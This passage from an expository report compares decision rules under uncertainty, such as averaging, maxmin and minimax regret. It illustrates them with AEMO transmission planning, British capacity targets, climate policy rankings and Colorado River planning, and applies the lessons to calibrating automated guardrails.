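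A designer can also test the settings against many possible probabilities. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) calculates how decision rules would perform across the whole range of possible probabilities before anyone uses them. No rule was best across the whole range. The best confidence level for building the credible set was 0.36 by the maxmin criterion but 0.1 by minimax regret. The people responsible should therefore agree on a criterion before they see the results, or they may pick the one that favours the settings they already have.

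### Practice in energy, climate and water planning

Engineers and public planners have faced the same choice for years, and some have documented how they make it. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) plans the country's main transmission lines. According to its *ISP Methodology* (2025), AEMO must rank its plans by their average benefit across weighted scenarios. It may also consider "least-worst weighted regrets", which is in effect Halpern and Leung's weighted rule with the scenario probabilities as weights. The chosen plan must also have a positive net benefit in the most likely scenario.

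AEMO illustrates this with seven invented plans. The table gives the two leading ones, with benefits in millions of dollars.

| | Scenario A (40%) | Scenario B (25%) | Scenario C (25%) | Scenario D (10%) | Weighted average | Largest weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 4 | 136 | 368 | 131 | 193 | 198 | 9 |
| Plan 7 | 126 | 351 | 141 | 194 | 193 | 7 |

Averaging favours plan 4, while weighted regret favours plan 7, whose average benefit is $5 million lower but which reduces the risk of overinvestment in scenario C. Plain maxmin would also favour plan 4, because its worst-case benefit is the highest of the seven plans. When AEMO changes one assumption in scenario B, plan 7 also has the highest average benefit, by 187 to 176.

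AEMO may choose the more cautious plan if it explains why that much caution reasonably reflects consumers' attitude to risk, and it consults a consumer panel about this. A guardrail's designers could do the same by using averaging as the baseline and, for every departure from it, stating the reason and how much worse the result is on average.

Someone still has to choose the weights. For its 2026 plan, AEMO (2025) published weights after asking 25 energy-sector representatives to assess the likelihood of key developments. Blending expert opinions assumes that the opinions are reasonably sound. Mudekereza (2025) proves in *Robust Social Planning* that, under certain conditions, a planner who fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted will adopt one person's belief instead of blending them.

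Britain uses minimax regret to decide how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter. Anderson and Zachary re-examined the 2015 calculation, which considered 19 scenarios and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. The two most extreme scenarios alone determined that figure, so the other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the method largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing extreme scenarios.

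Later reviews suggest that the problem has persisted. The Panel of Technical Experts (2024), which examines the targets for the government, warned that critics might see one of them as increasingly risk averse. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) describes a target of 5.0 gigawatts, which is 0.4 gigawatts above the minimax-regret result. The system operator had moved much of the uncertainty into statistical simulations, which left fewer scenarios for the regret calculation, and it added the 0.4 gigawatts to stay as cautious as in earlier years. The panel supports the addition but wants a more formal basis for it.

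The panel also points out that the operator has a reason to be too cautious, because it would share the blame for a blackout but doesn't pay for surplus capacity. The panel found no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited its position. A team that gets blamed for incidents but not for blocked tasks has the same incentive, so someone outside the team should count the harmless actions its guardrail blocks.

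Heal and Millner report that climate economics has usually used expected utility, which means averaging. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) instead ranks emissions policies by their largest regret across models, and compares this with ranking them by mean regret. The second method is equivalent to averaging with equal weights, because the best possible result under each model is the same whichever policy is being ranked. Both methods favour stringent policies and give similar results until 2050, but after that they differ on when emissions should become net negative.

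The Bureau of Reclamation used a rule other than these four in planning for the Colorado River. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that scientists disagree on how to assign probabilities to future river flows. The bureau therefore simulated each option in 1,200 possible futures and ranked the options by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. It chose this measure partly because experts could set a suitable goal for each resource, from water deliveries to fish. The method avoids explicit probabilities, but it counts every future equally, so adding near-copies of one future could change the ranking.

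The bureau also looked for the conditions under which each option fails. For example, one option would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river's average flow over ten years dropped below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst ten years on record averaged 11.8 million. A guardrail could similarly report to a reviewer that the server change is dangerous if any critical service depends on the old Python version, and the reviewer can check whether any does.

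The analysis did not settle the decision. The seven states that share the river failed to agree on long-term rules, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The bureau's preferred option is a ten-year framework, instead of new guidelines lasting about 20 years. The framework can adapt to changing river conditions and to any later agreement.
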